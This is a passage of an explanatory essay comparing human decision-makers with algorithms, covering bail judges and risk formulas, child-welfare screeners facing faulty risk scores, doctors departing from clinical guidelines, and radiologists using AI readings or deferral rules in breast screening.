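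These differences suggest another explanation for the results. Treatment or supervision may itself keep defendants out of trouble, so some high-skill judges may be better than their colleagues at preventing misconduct but no better at predicting it. The study can't separate the two skills because it treats every decision as a choice between release and detention. The distinction would matter to a court deciding what to do next, because a judge who is good at choosing conditions could choose them just as well for defendants whom a formula had picked for release.

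### Whether judges want only what the law allows

The method assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. Under the law in this city, judges may consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on his risk of misconduct. The court explicitly tells them not to pursue other aims, but a judge may have them anyway.

She might, for instance, care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different definitions of misconduct. They found that 76% of judges did worse than the formula when only missed court dates counted, 89% when only new arrests counted, and 94% when only arrests for violent crime counted. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, the share was 91%. Judges who predicted better than the formula also tended to have smaller gaps between their release rates for white and non-white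 defendants who posed the same risk, so the low-skill judges were not giving up accuracy for racial equality either.

The researchers also compared judges with the formula separately by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the formula. This comparison accounts for judges who are more lenient toward all young defendants, for example, but not for leniency based on facts missing from the data.

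A judge may, for instance, release a risky defendant so that his children can keep their home, and do so ahead of a safer defendant. Even if she predicted both men's risks perfectly, the method will count her choice as a ranking mistake. It is a mistake by the legal standard, but training her to predict better would not change her choice.

In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the data from Kleinberg's study with weaker assumptions about what judges want. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20% of judges still made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using a formula only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. Whether using it for every decision was better depended on how one weighed crime against detention. Justifying limits on overrides in particular kinds of cases therefore takes fewer assumptions about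 values than justifying a complete ban.

Judges' departures from a risk score are harder to evaluate in sentencing than in bail, because the law lets sentencing judges consider what punishment a crime deserves and whether punishment will deter others, as well as the risk that the offender will reoffend. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, always following its recommendations would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. That estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which is the kind of assumption that Angelova and colleagues avoid. A judge who imprisons someone against the score's recommendation may also think the crime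 deserves prison, and data on reoffending could not show that she was wrong about that.

A departure can be criticised even if it might express a value. Stevenson and Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status and job predicted more lenient departures. Some of these could have a defensible reason, such as the extra harm that prison does to a man who would lose his job. They also found that judges departed towards longer sentences for Black offenders, and there is no defensible reason for that.

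### When the recommendation changes the decision

The formula's recommendation can itself change what judges decide, even when it gives them no new information.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measured how adding a recommendation to a risk rating changed bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already received a rating of each defendant's predicted risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy also recommended not setting money bail for defendants rated low or moderate, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Albright compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the policy made no such recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

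The policy also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had been ignoring, so the recommendation doesn't account for the whole increase. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. A similar pattern appears in the mid-Atlantic city, where release rates dropped by 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

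Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If she releases someone as the formula recommends and he commits a crime, the formula's designers share the blame, whereas she takes all of it if she released him against the recommendation. Judges may therefore follow some recommendations they think are wrong, and those disagreements won't appear in a record of overrides.

Elections seem to add to this pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges running for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. This left them with fewer overrides to explain to voters, but misconduct rates hardly changed, so their decisions weren't noticeably better.

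The most direct way to learn how a formula affects judges' decisions is to show them its score in some cases and withhold it in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a widely used score called the Public Safety Assessment (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Court staff calculated the score for every case but showed it to the judge only when the case number was even. The first results cover 1,891 people.

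| | Judge saw the score | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|
| Released without paying bail | 74% | 75% |
| Missed a court date | 30% | 29% |
| Committed a new crime | 27% | 28% |

The score made almost no difference overall. But with about 950 people in each group, the margin of error on the two kinds of misconduct is around four percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the 2.4 points in the mid-Atlantic city. Judges in both halves of the trial could also decide as they liked, so it measured the value of showing them a formula, not the value of letting them override one. To measure the latter, a court would have to make the formula's recommendation binding in a random share of cases, as the car-parts retailer did with its stocking tool.

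Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial in 2025 to estimate how the formula would have done alone. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the formula made more mistakes than the judges, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it. Imai and colleagues had also found its recommendations too severe, unless one considers a new crime much worse than locking someone up unnecessarily.

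This result and the one from the mid-Atlantic city can both be right, because the two studies compared judges with the formula in different ways. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the formula by the recommendations it made, so a cut-off that was too strict would count against it even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off by comparing judge and formula at the same release rate. In Dane County, judges may have improved on the formula mostly by being more lenient. If so, the county could get much of the same benefit by raising the score at which the formula recommends cash bail.

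## Child-protection screeners and faulty risk scores

The mid-Atlantic bail judges mostly did worse than the formula they overrode. Overrides seem to have helped more at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where for about a year and a half the formula sometimes displayed the wrong score.

When somebody reports a family to the hotline, a caseworker takes the call, looks the family up in the county's database and recommends whether to investigate. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a formula the county introduced in August 2016, and passes the report and the score to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors, and describe this routine in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*.

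The first version of the tool predicted whether somebody would report a child again within two years if the county didn't investigate, and whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did. The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and screeners saw only the highest score for any child in the family. The county later dropped the first prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by its Department of Human Services.

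If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the call for mandatory investigation. A supervisor could still decline to investigate but had to document the reason. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors declined for 21% of flagged children.

### Scores with the family's history missing

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool's data. Some wrongly returned zero, so a family with six earlier reports might have appeared to have none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

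De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. They studied 11,802 calls for which screeners had seen a score and were free to choose whether to investigate, which excludes calls about bodily injury or sexual abuse that the county had to investigate by law. If screeners had always followed the tool, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was correct. The table shows what they did when the displayed score was between 11 and 15.

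| Correct score | Calls investigated | Investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the displayed score | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Equal to or lower than the displayed score | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners investigated the underrated families about twice as often, and investigators were more likely to find that those families needed help. Among calls that deserved the mandatory flag, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

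The screeners knew what the caller had alleged and could read the family's real history in the database, and the fault affected neither. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues rightly ask whether people who start work after a tool arrives will be as good at reading the raw records.

These results don't establish that screeners recognised faulty scores. Screeners who ignored the tool would have produced much the same table, because the families whose risk it underrated had worse histories. But screeners did respond to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, while the share they investigated among calls that warranted the flag rose from 58% to 71%.

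In a follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that they could partly predict the scoring errors from the facts of the case. They then compared underrated families with families who had correctly received the scores the underrated families should have had. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher for the underrated families. If screeners had only been correcting the error, they would have treated the two groups alike, so the underrated families probably posed more risk than even their correct scores implied.

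The recalculated scores may also be flawed, because some facts about a family, such as who the alleged abuser was, could change after the call. If an investigation uncovered something that raised the recalculated score, the screener who ordered the investigation would seem to have spotted an error that was not there when she decided. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

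Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake, but Fogliato and colleagues count only 41 mistaken flags, so the gap could easily be chance. The follow-up found hints that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely and that these investigations led to services less often. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, which may have contributed by making it easier to follow the flag.

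Although screeners compensated for many of the low scores, some scores remained wrong until December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, though they might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the database. Written reasons could also have helped, because a few dozen notes such as "score of 4, but six earlier reports" would have revealed the false zeros. But the rule about documenting reasons covered calls the tool had flagged as high risk, and the false zeros mostly made scores too low.

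### Smaller racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They compared the resulting gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated with the gap under the screeners' actual decisions. The same team repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison, but measured the gap between calls that involved at least one Black child and all other calls.

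| Analysis | Tool alone | Screeners with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 71.0% and 51.0%, a gap of 20.0 points | 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9.0 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 67.9% and 50.0%, a gap of 17.9 points | 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points | 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because it assumes the same number of calls would be investigated under the tool as under the screeners. The corrected-data row partly compares a strict policy with a lenient one, since following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58% of children, compared with about 47% under the screeners. Screeners reduced the gap in all three analyses. Introducing the tool doesn't seem to have changed the gap much, since Fogliato and colleagues also found a gap of nine points before it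 was in use.

Screeners could have narrowed the racial gap without any skill at choosing the right families. If they had followed the tool for half the children and tossed a coin for the rest, the 20-point gap would have shrunk to 10 points, about what Cheng and colleagues observed, because the coin would have treated both races alike. The smallest gap also isn't necessarily the fairest, since one group of children may be in greater danger.

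The interviews suggest that screeners' judgments were better than random. One caseworker wanted to close a case with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. This closely matches the broken-leg example. Several screeners also thought the tool overestimated the risk to children in families who had used public services, and some tried to adjust for the over-reporting of Black families.

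Other decisions looked more like re-weighing facts, which Dawes and colleagues distrust. One caseworker overrode a score of 11 because the case combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and bad teeth. She said that one or two of these would not have been enough. She may have been right, but we can't determine that from one anecdote.

### When an investigation changes the outcome

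Cheng and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy. They counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

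The county can follow every child, whereas bail judges' decisions leave some outcomes missing. But better data alone would not show whether screeners' overrides help, because these studies judge the decision to investigate by what later happens to the child, and that depends partly on whether anybody visits.

Suppose the tool recommends investigating 100 children whom the screeners leave alone, and investigators would have removed 20 of them. Since nobody visits, the county removes only 5, after later reports. If removal were the only test, the tool would get credit for 5 correct recommendations instead of 20. Counting repeat reports could have the opposite effect and overstate the tool's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues assume that a child is more likely to be reported again if the county hasn't investigated, and each of those reports would count in the tool's favor.

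Injuries and removals can mislead in opposite directions when used to judge a screener's decisions. If a screener correctly sends an investigator to a dangerous home and the visit prevents an injury, the child's medical record will make the visit look unnecessary. If the investigator removes a child from a fairly safe home, the screener's decision to send him will look right. Whether a family receives services is a flawed measure for a similar reason. Only families that receive a visit can qualify, and an employee of the same agency decides whether they do.

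### A randomised trial of showing the score

A randomised trial avoids part of this problem. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. A tool similar to Allegheny's predicted each child's chance of entering foster care within two years. The tool showed teams the score for a random half of households and hid it for the rest. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was shown.

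Grimon and Mills judged the results by statewide hospital records, which the agency does not control. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries, self-harm and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Comparing later harm in the two groups also captures any injuries that investigations prevented.

Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the team could see. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. Grimon and Mills put the fall at 29% in a January 2025 draft. The evidence is moderately strong. All six kinds of hospital visit used to measure harm became less common, and children whose scores were visible had about as many hospital visits overall as other children, so families were probably not just avoiding doctors. But the injury data are compatible with anything from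 a fall of over 40% to a very slight rise, and Grimon and Mills specified the six outcomes in advance but not the index that combines them.

The workers seem to have got these results by choosing better among families with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of families whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. When the team had seen the score, its notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation.

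The tool did not use that allegation, which is the main obstacle to automating the decision. Under state law, the county must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and should not investigate a family with a long history if the new complaint doesn't amount to abuse or neglect. The tool also predicted which children were in danger, not which children a visit would help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, and another visit to them might have added little.

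Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the tool would have done alone, in both preventing harm and treating groups fairly. They had to estimate this because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the tool decide alone for any group of families. Like the Dane County bail trial, this trial measured the value of showing workers a score, not of letting them override it. The tool also leaves out the allegation, so the result is weaker evidence against replacing workers with a tool that includes it.

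Workers elsewhere may follow a score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised trial in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. The trial also found fewer later referrals for maltreatment. This is encouraging, but moving a child to a foster home also changes who is around to report a problem, so referrals are weaker evidence of safety than hospital records.

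### Catching a fault and out-predicting a formula

A screener doesn't have to predict better than a working formula to notice that a score of 4 is odd for a family with six earlier reports. She only needs a rough idea of what the score should be and access to the records behind it. There is fairly good evidence from Allegheny that screeners limited the damage when scores were too low. The evidence that they could beat the tool when its inputs were correct is much weaker, because that comparison changed direction when the county corrected its data.

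This matters for scoring overrides, because a record collected while the formula works will miss the benefit of catching its faults. Suppose overrides lose one correct decision per 100 cases when the formula works and gain 20 per 100 when it is faulty. If a share *f* of cases comes from periods when it is faulty, overriding breaks even when

20*f* = 1 − *f*,

or when *f* is 1/21, about 5%. A county could therefore have a good reason to keep overrides that lose slightly in a normal year.

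It could also look for faults directly by comparing the tool's inputs with the database every night, which would probably have exposed the false zeros within days. If such checks cut the faulty share to 1%, the overrides in this example would lose 0.99 correct decisions per 100 cases and gain only 0.2.

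## Doctors who depart from guidelines or AI readings

A doctor who has examined a patient usually knows things that a guideline leaves out, just as child-protection screeners knew about an allegation that their tool did not use. A hospital can let doctors depart from the guideline whenever they see a reason to, or it can decide in advance which cases go to a doctor and leave the rest to a formula. The second approach is called deferral.

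### Who gets a blood thinner

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, makes a stroke about five times as likely. Warfarin thins the blood and prevents many of these strokes, but it can cause dangerous bleeding. In 2006, American cardiologists began to decide whether to prescribe it using a points table called CHADS2. The table gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. Their guidelines recommended a blood thinner for patients with at least two points and allowed doctors to give the others aspirin.

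Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 113,000 patients newly diagnosed in the US veterans' health service between 2002 and 2013. They searched the notes of nearly 5,800 doctors for each one's first mention of the score. After that mention, the doctor's prescription rate fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring patients. But doctors who had mentioned the score still went against the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so ignorance of the guideline can't explain most departures.

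To judge the departures, the researchers needed to know how much each patient stood to gain from warfarin. Nobody can observe this directly, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. The researchers therefore pooled eight trials that had assigned blood thinners at random, and used machine learning to estimate how the benefit varied with patients' age, blood pressure, medical history and other characteristics, many of which are not in CHADS2. To check the method, they used seven trials at a time to predict the benefits in the eighth. The predictions were informative, but the predicted differences between patients were about twice as large as the actual ones, so the researchers shrank them.

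They then applied the estimates to the veterans and calculated that warfarin would prevent about 3 strokes a year per 100 patients at the 10th percentile of benefit and 6 at the 90th. CHADS2 accounted for about half of this variation.

Doctors treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented, about as many as if they had chosen the same number of patients at random. If they had been departing from the guideline because they could tell who would benefit, the patients they treated should have had more to gain than average. The table compares their choices with two strict rules that treat the same number of people.

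| Who receives the treatment | Share of preventable strokes prevented |
|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 49.4% |
| Patients with the highest CHADS2 scores | 56.3% |
| Patients with the largest estimated benefit | 60.3% |

The comparison keeps the number of treatments fixed, so a doctor's general caution about warfarin doesn't affect it. Comparing bail judges with a formula at the same release rate similarly removed the effect of their leniency. Strictly following CHADS2 would have prevented 14% more strokes than the doctors did, or about 28 more per 10,000 patients, and following the fuller estimates would have prevented 22% more.

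The doctors might still have known something that the trials did not record. Abaluck and colleagues worked out which kinds of patients doctors tended to treat, and found no sign that those patients had gained more in the trials than the estimates predicted. They also added facts from the veterans' records that the trials lacked, such as dizziness, earlier injuries and alcohol abuse, but these explained very little of what the doctors did. Neither check could detect something that a doctor noticed but nobody wrote down.

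### Counting the bleeding differently

The study also assumed that warfarin increased every patient's risk of bleeding by the same amount, 1.8 extra bleeds per 100 patients a year, because the trials had given no reliable evidence of differences. Doctors often say they avoid warfarin in frail patients for fear of bleeding, but under this assumption they could get no credit for doing so.

The same researchers largely reversed their conclusion when they relaxed the assumption. In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, a set of presentation slides, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) estimate that the veterans' risk of bleeding without treatment was 5.0%, compared with 2.7% for patients in the trials. Veterans for whom warfarin would prevent more strokes also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding. If warfarin multiplies each patient's existing bleeding risk, CHADS2 directs the drug towards the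 people it harms most.

The table uses two invented groups of patients to show how much this can matter. It assumes that warfarin causes 1.8 extra bleeds per 100 people at an average risk of 5%.

| Group | Strokes prevented per 100 | Extra bleeds if harm is equal | Extra bleeds if harm follows risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, 10% bleeding risk | 6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Low score, 3% bleeding risk | 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

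If treatment harms both groups equally, it prevents 3.3 strokes per extra bleed in the high-score group and 1.7 in the low-score group, so the guideline ranks the groups correctly. If harm rises with risk, the figures are 1.7 for the high-score group and 2.8 for the low-score group, so the guideline ranks them in the wrong order.

In the 2025 analysis, no doctors do better than CHADS2 if the harm from bleeding is unrelated to the benefit, but more than 90% do if the harm is proportional to each patient's risk. We can't tell from the trials which is true, because the estimated link between bleeding risk and bleeding harm has a standard error larger than the estimate.

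The 90% figure is weaker evidence of doctors' skill than it seems. When harm rises with risk, CHADS2 can do worse than treating patients at random, so a doctor could beat it without any skill. Better evidence in the doctors' favor is that they generally considered both stroke prevention and bleeding risk, while the score covers only strokes.

Abaluck and colleagues also derive a rule that guards against a wrong assumption about bleeding. It favors patients with more to gain while keeping the treated group's average bleeding risk equal to that of all patients, so the group will have the same number of extra bleeds under either assumption. According to Chan's summary of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them works better than strictly following the known guidelines. Doctors' pooled habits may therefore be a better guide than the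 official score, even if individual doctors depart from it erratically.

Patients at higher risk may also suffer more harm from a drug. *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms* (Abaluck, Agha and Shah, 2025) reports that after starting a cancer drug, patients at the 90th percentile of risk had an increase in serious side effects 2.5 times as large as patients at the 10th percentile, yet they were four times less likely to enroll in a trial. Warfarin may be different, but a guideline based on healthier patients could easily miss this kind of harm. Medical commentators often assume that following guidelines beats doctors' own judgment, but according to VoxEU's *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement*, "there is no welfare analysis that supports this belief".

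### What doctors do when they are the patients

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors and their close relatives in Sweden follow guidelines about prescription drugs less often than other people do. If people departed from guidelines because they didn't understand them, we would expect the opposite. The study used records on 5.9 million people and covered 63 guidelines, such as taking statins after a heart attack or avoiding certain sleeping pills in old age. People without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. Similar people who were doctors, or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child, followed them 50.6% of the time. For doctors themselves, the gap was 8.4 percentage points.

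Income is an unlikely explanation. Doctors earn more than most people, and richer Swedes tend to follow guidelines more closely, so income should have narrowed the gap, not caused it. Adding more detail about patients' health also made little difference to the gap. Doctors' families were 3.4 points less likely to follow guidelines against taking a drug and 2.9 points less likely to follow guidelines in favor of one. If they were just more comfortable taking medicine, they should have broken mainly the guidelines against taking a drug.

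The remaining explanation is expertise. If doctors' families know when a guideline is unreliable, they should depart most from those with weak evidence. For drugs in pregnancy, the gap was 2.3 points for the weaker warnings and 1.2 for the stronger ones, as this explanation predicts. But for other guidelines, it was 3.7 points where the evidence was weaker and 3.4 where it was strongest, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing which guidelines are weak can therefore explain only part of the gap.

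Of the four types of guideline, those for antibiotics had the largest gap, 5.2 points. These guidelines recommend starting with a drug that attacks a narrow range of bacteria, which protects the public from resistance but may not be what a patient would prefer. A doctor who wants a stronger drug for her own child may predict its effects accurately and still put the child first, in which case her expertise would make the override better for the child but worse for everyone else.

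Finkelstein and colleagues did not measure whether the departures improved anyone's health, and they rightly leave open whether the families were well informed or overconfident. Their result is evidence that ignorance is not the main cause of departures. It doesn't conflict with the 2022 warfarin study, because people can know a guideline well and still be wrong to reject it.

### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

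An experiment can separate what a doctor knows from what a formula adds by controlling who sees which information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. One analysis of the data covers 140 radiologists. Of the 136 whose prior experience with AI tools is known, 73 had used them. The radiologists estimated each patient's chance of having various conditions, under four arrangements.

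| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No patient history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| Patient history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The AI had only the X-ray, so only the radiologists could use the patient's history. Seeing the history improved their accuracy. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve it on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions tended to help when the AI was confident and to do harm when it was unsure. The AI was also older than today's, as one part of the experiment ran from January to May 2022, according to its registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023).

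Agarwal and colleagues trace the disappointing average to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. The second mistake is easy to make because agreement feels like confirmation. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, so the odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI then flags the patient. If its evidence were separate and equally strong, the radiologist should multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI reacted to the same shadow, its flag adds no evidence and the probability is still 31%.

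Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but make the second worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

### Sorting the cases in advance

A deferral rule starts with past cases for which the hospital has the model's answer, the doctor's answer and the truth. The hospital groups these cases by something it will know before the doctor gets involved, usually the model's confidence. For each group it estimates the model's error rate, *m*, and the doctor's, *d*. It also puts a price on the doctor's time, *c*, in the same units as the errors. A new case goes to the doctor if

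*d* + *c* < *m*,

and otherwise the model decides. If missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, the hospital uses the expected cost of each party's errors instead of their number.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans in three bands of confidence.

| Model's confidence | Scans | Model's errors per 100 | Doctor's errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very sure | 600 | 1 | 3 |
| Fairly sure | 300 | 8 | 7 |
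| Unsure | 100 | 30 | 15 |

The model alone would make 60 errors and the doctor alone 54. If the doctor's time didn't matter, she would read the two lower bands, and the total would fall to 42. Now suppose the hospital counts every 100 scans she reads as equivalent to two errors. In the middle band, she makes 7 errors per 100 scans, which becomes 9 when her time is included. The model makes 8, so those scans go to the model as well. The total is then 45 errors, but the doctor reads 100 scans instead of 400. Including her time, the total is equivalent to 47 errors, compared with 50 if she also read the middle band and 74 if she read everything.

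The choice in the middle band is almost even, and the hospital's data wouldn't settle it, because with 300 scans a difference of one error per 100 is only about half a standard error. The case for giving the doctor the scans with uncertain AI readings is much stronger.

Deferral avoids the double counting by the radiologists in Agarwal's study, because the doctor can read her scans without seeing the model's answer. But she never sees the other scans, so if the notes on a patient in the top band contain the equivalent of a broken leg, nobody will notice. An override policy could save that patient, but it would help overall only if doctors didn't also overrule the model on many others where it was right.

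*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns such a rule from data. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinicians' decision and the eventual diagnosis, but not the image. It uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians were more reliable at each score. New cases with scores in the range where the clinicians were more reliable go to the clinicians, and the AI decides the others.

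The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from British breast screening, where two radiologists read each scan and disagreements go to arbitration. It would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems they tried. These results are promising, but the clinicians had read easy and hard cases mixed together, so the data can't show how they would read if they saw only the cases CoDoC deferred to them.

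### Breast-screening trials

Sweden's MASAI trial, the largest randomized test of using AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the more suspicious scans, marks showing where to look.

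In results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, since some would never have caused harm. The main results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore count interval cancers, which are found after a clear screen and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which is just within the researchers' preset limit of a 20% increase. So the trial gives good evidence that screening with AI was not much worse at catching cancers, and weaker evidence that it was better.

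MASAI tests deferral and assistance together. The score determined which scans got a second radiologist, which is deferral of the second reading, but the score and the marks also assisted whoever read the scan. Separating the two effects would require a third group in which the software allocated the readings but didn't show radiologists the score or the marks.

Germany's PRAIM study (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests AI assistance. It followed about 463,000 women whose scans were each read by two radiologists, who could choose whether to use an AI viewer. The software labeled some scans as normal and alerted radiologists who were about to pass a scan it rated very suspicious. Radiologists using it detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall women for further tests more often. Use of the viewer was not randomized, so the researchers had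 to adjust for differences between the two groups.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,600 women that reported in 2023, tested whether an AI could replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan. Both radiologists and the AI read every scan separately. The AI and one radiologist together led to the detection of 261 cancers, and the two radiologists to 250. None of these three studies let the AI clear a woman without a radiologist looking at her scan, which is what CoDoC would do for many patients.

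### Hard cases and unfamiliar patients

A deferral rule relies on the doctor's past error rate, but that rate comes from a mixture of easy and hard scans. If only the hard ones reach her, she may tire sooner or lose her sense of what a normal scan looks like. In the example, the doctor makes 15 errors per 100 unsure scans. Deferring to her would remain worthwhile until she made 28, because the model makes 30 and her time counts as 2 errors. A hospital can therefore tolerate a large decline in her accuracy in the unsure band, but almost none in the middle band.

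Her accuracy could also improve. In a 2013 experiment by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed about 30% of cancers when the researchers slipped test scans into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half of the scans showed cancer. Reading a higher share of suspicious scans might therefore help doctors find cancers, though perhaps with more false alarms. The MASAI results are somewhat reassuring about false alarms, since the share of screened women who were recalled and turned out to be healthy rose only from 1.4% to 1.5%. But the radiologists in MASAI also had the marks, and they still read the easy scans.

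Errors that a model makes with high confidence are harder to guard against, because the rule uses the model's confidence to decide whether anyone should check. A model trained mostly on healthy volunteers may report equally high confidence for a frail patient with five illnesses. One safeguard is a separate test that identifies patients unlike those in the training data and sends them to a doctor whatever the model's confidence. Another is to send doctors a random sample of the high-confidence cases. In the example, checking 5% of the very-sure scans would add 30 readings per 1,000 scans. At the usual error rate in that band, 1 per 100, those 30 would contain at least one model error about one time in four. If the rate rose to 10 per 100, they would contain about three errors on average.

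PRAIM gives some idea of what such checks might find. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had labeled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. The software's alerts led to 541 recalls, which found 204 cancers. If the software had cleared the normal scans without a radiologist, those 20 cancers would have been diagnosed later, but 1,885 healthy women would have been spared a recall. By the break-even rule, these overrides were worthwhile only if delaying the diagnosis of a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

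## Pilots and missile-warning officers

Researchers could judge the German radiologists' overrides because there were 1,905 of them. An officer watching for nuclear missiles may see only one convincing alarm in a career, and most pilots never have to choose between a controller and a collision warning, so neither group can offer a track record before being allowed to decide.

### A satellite alarm in 1983

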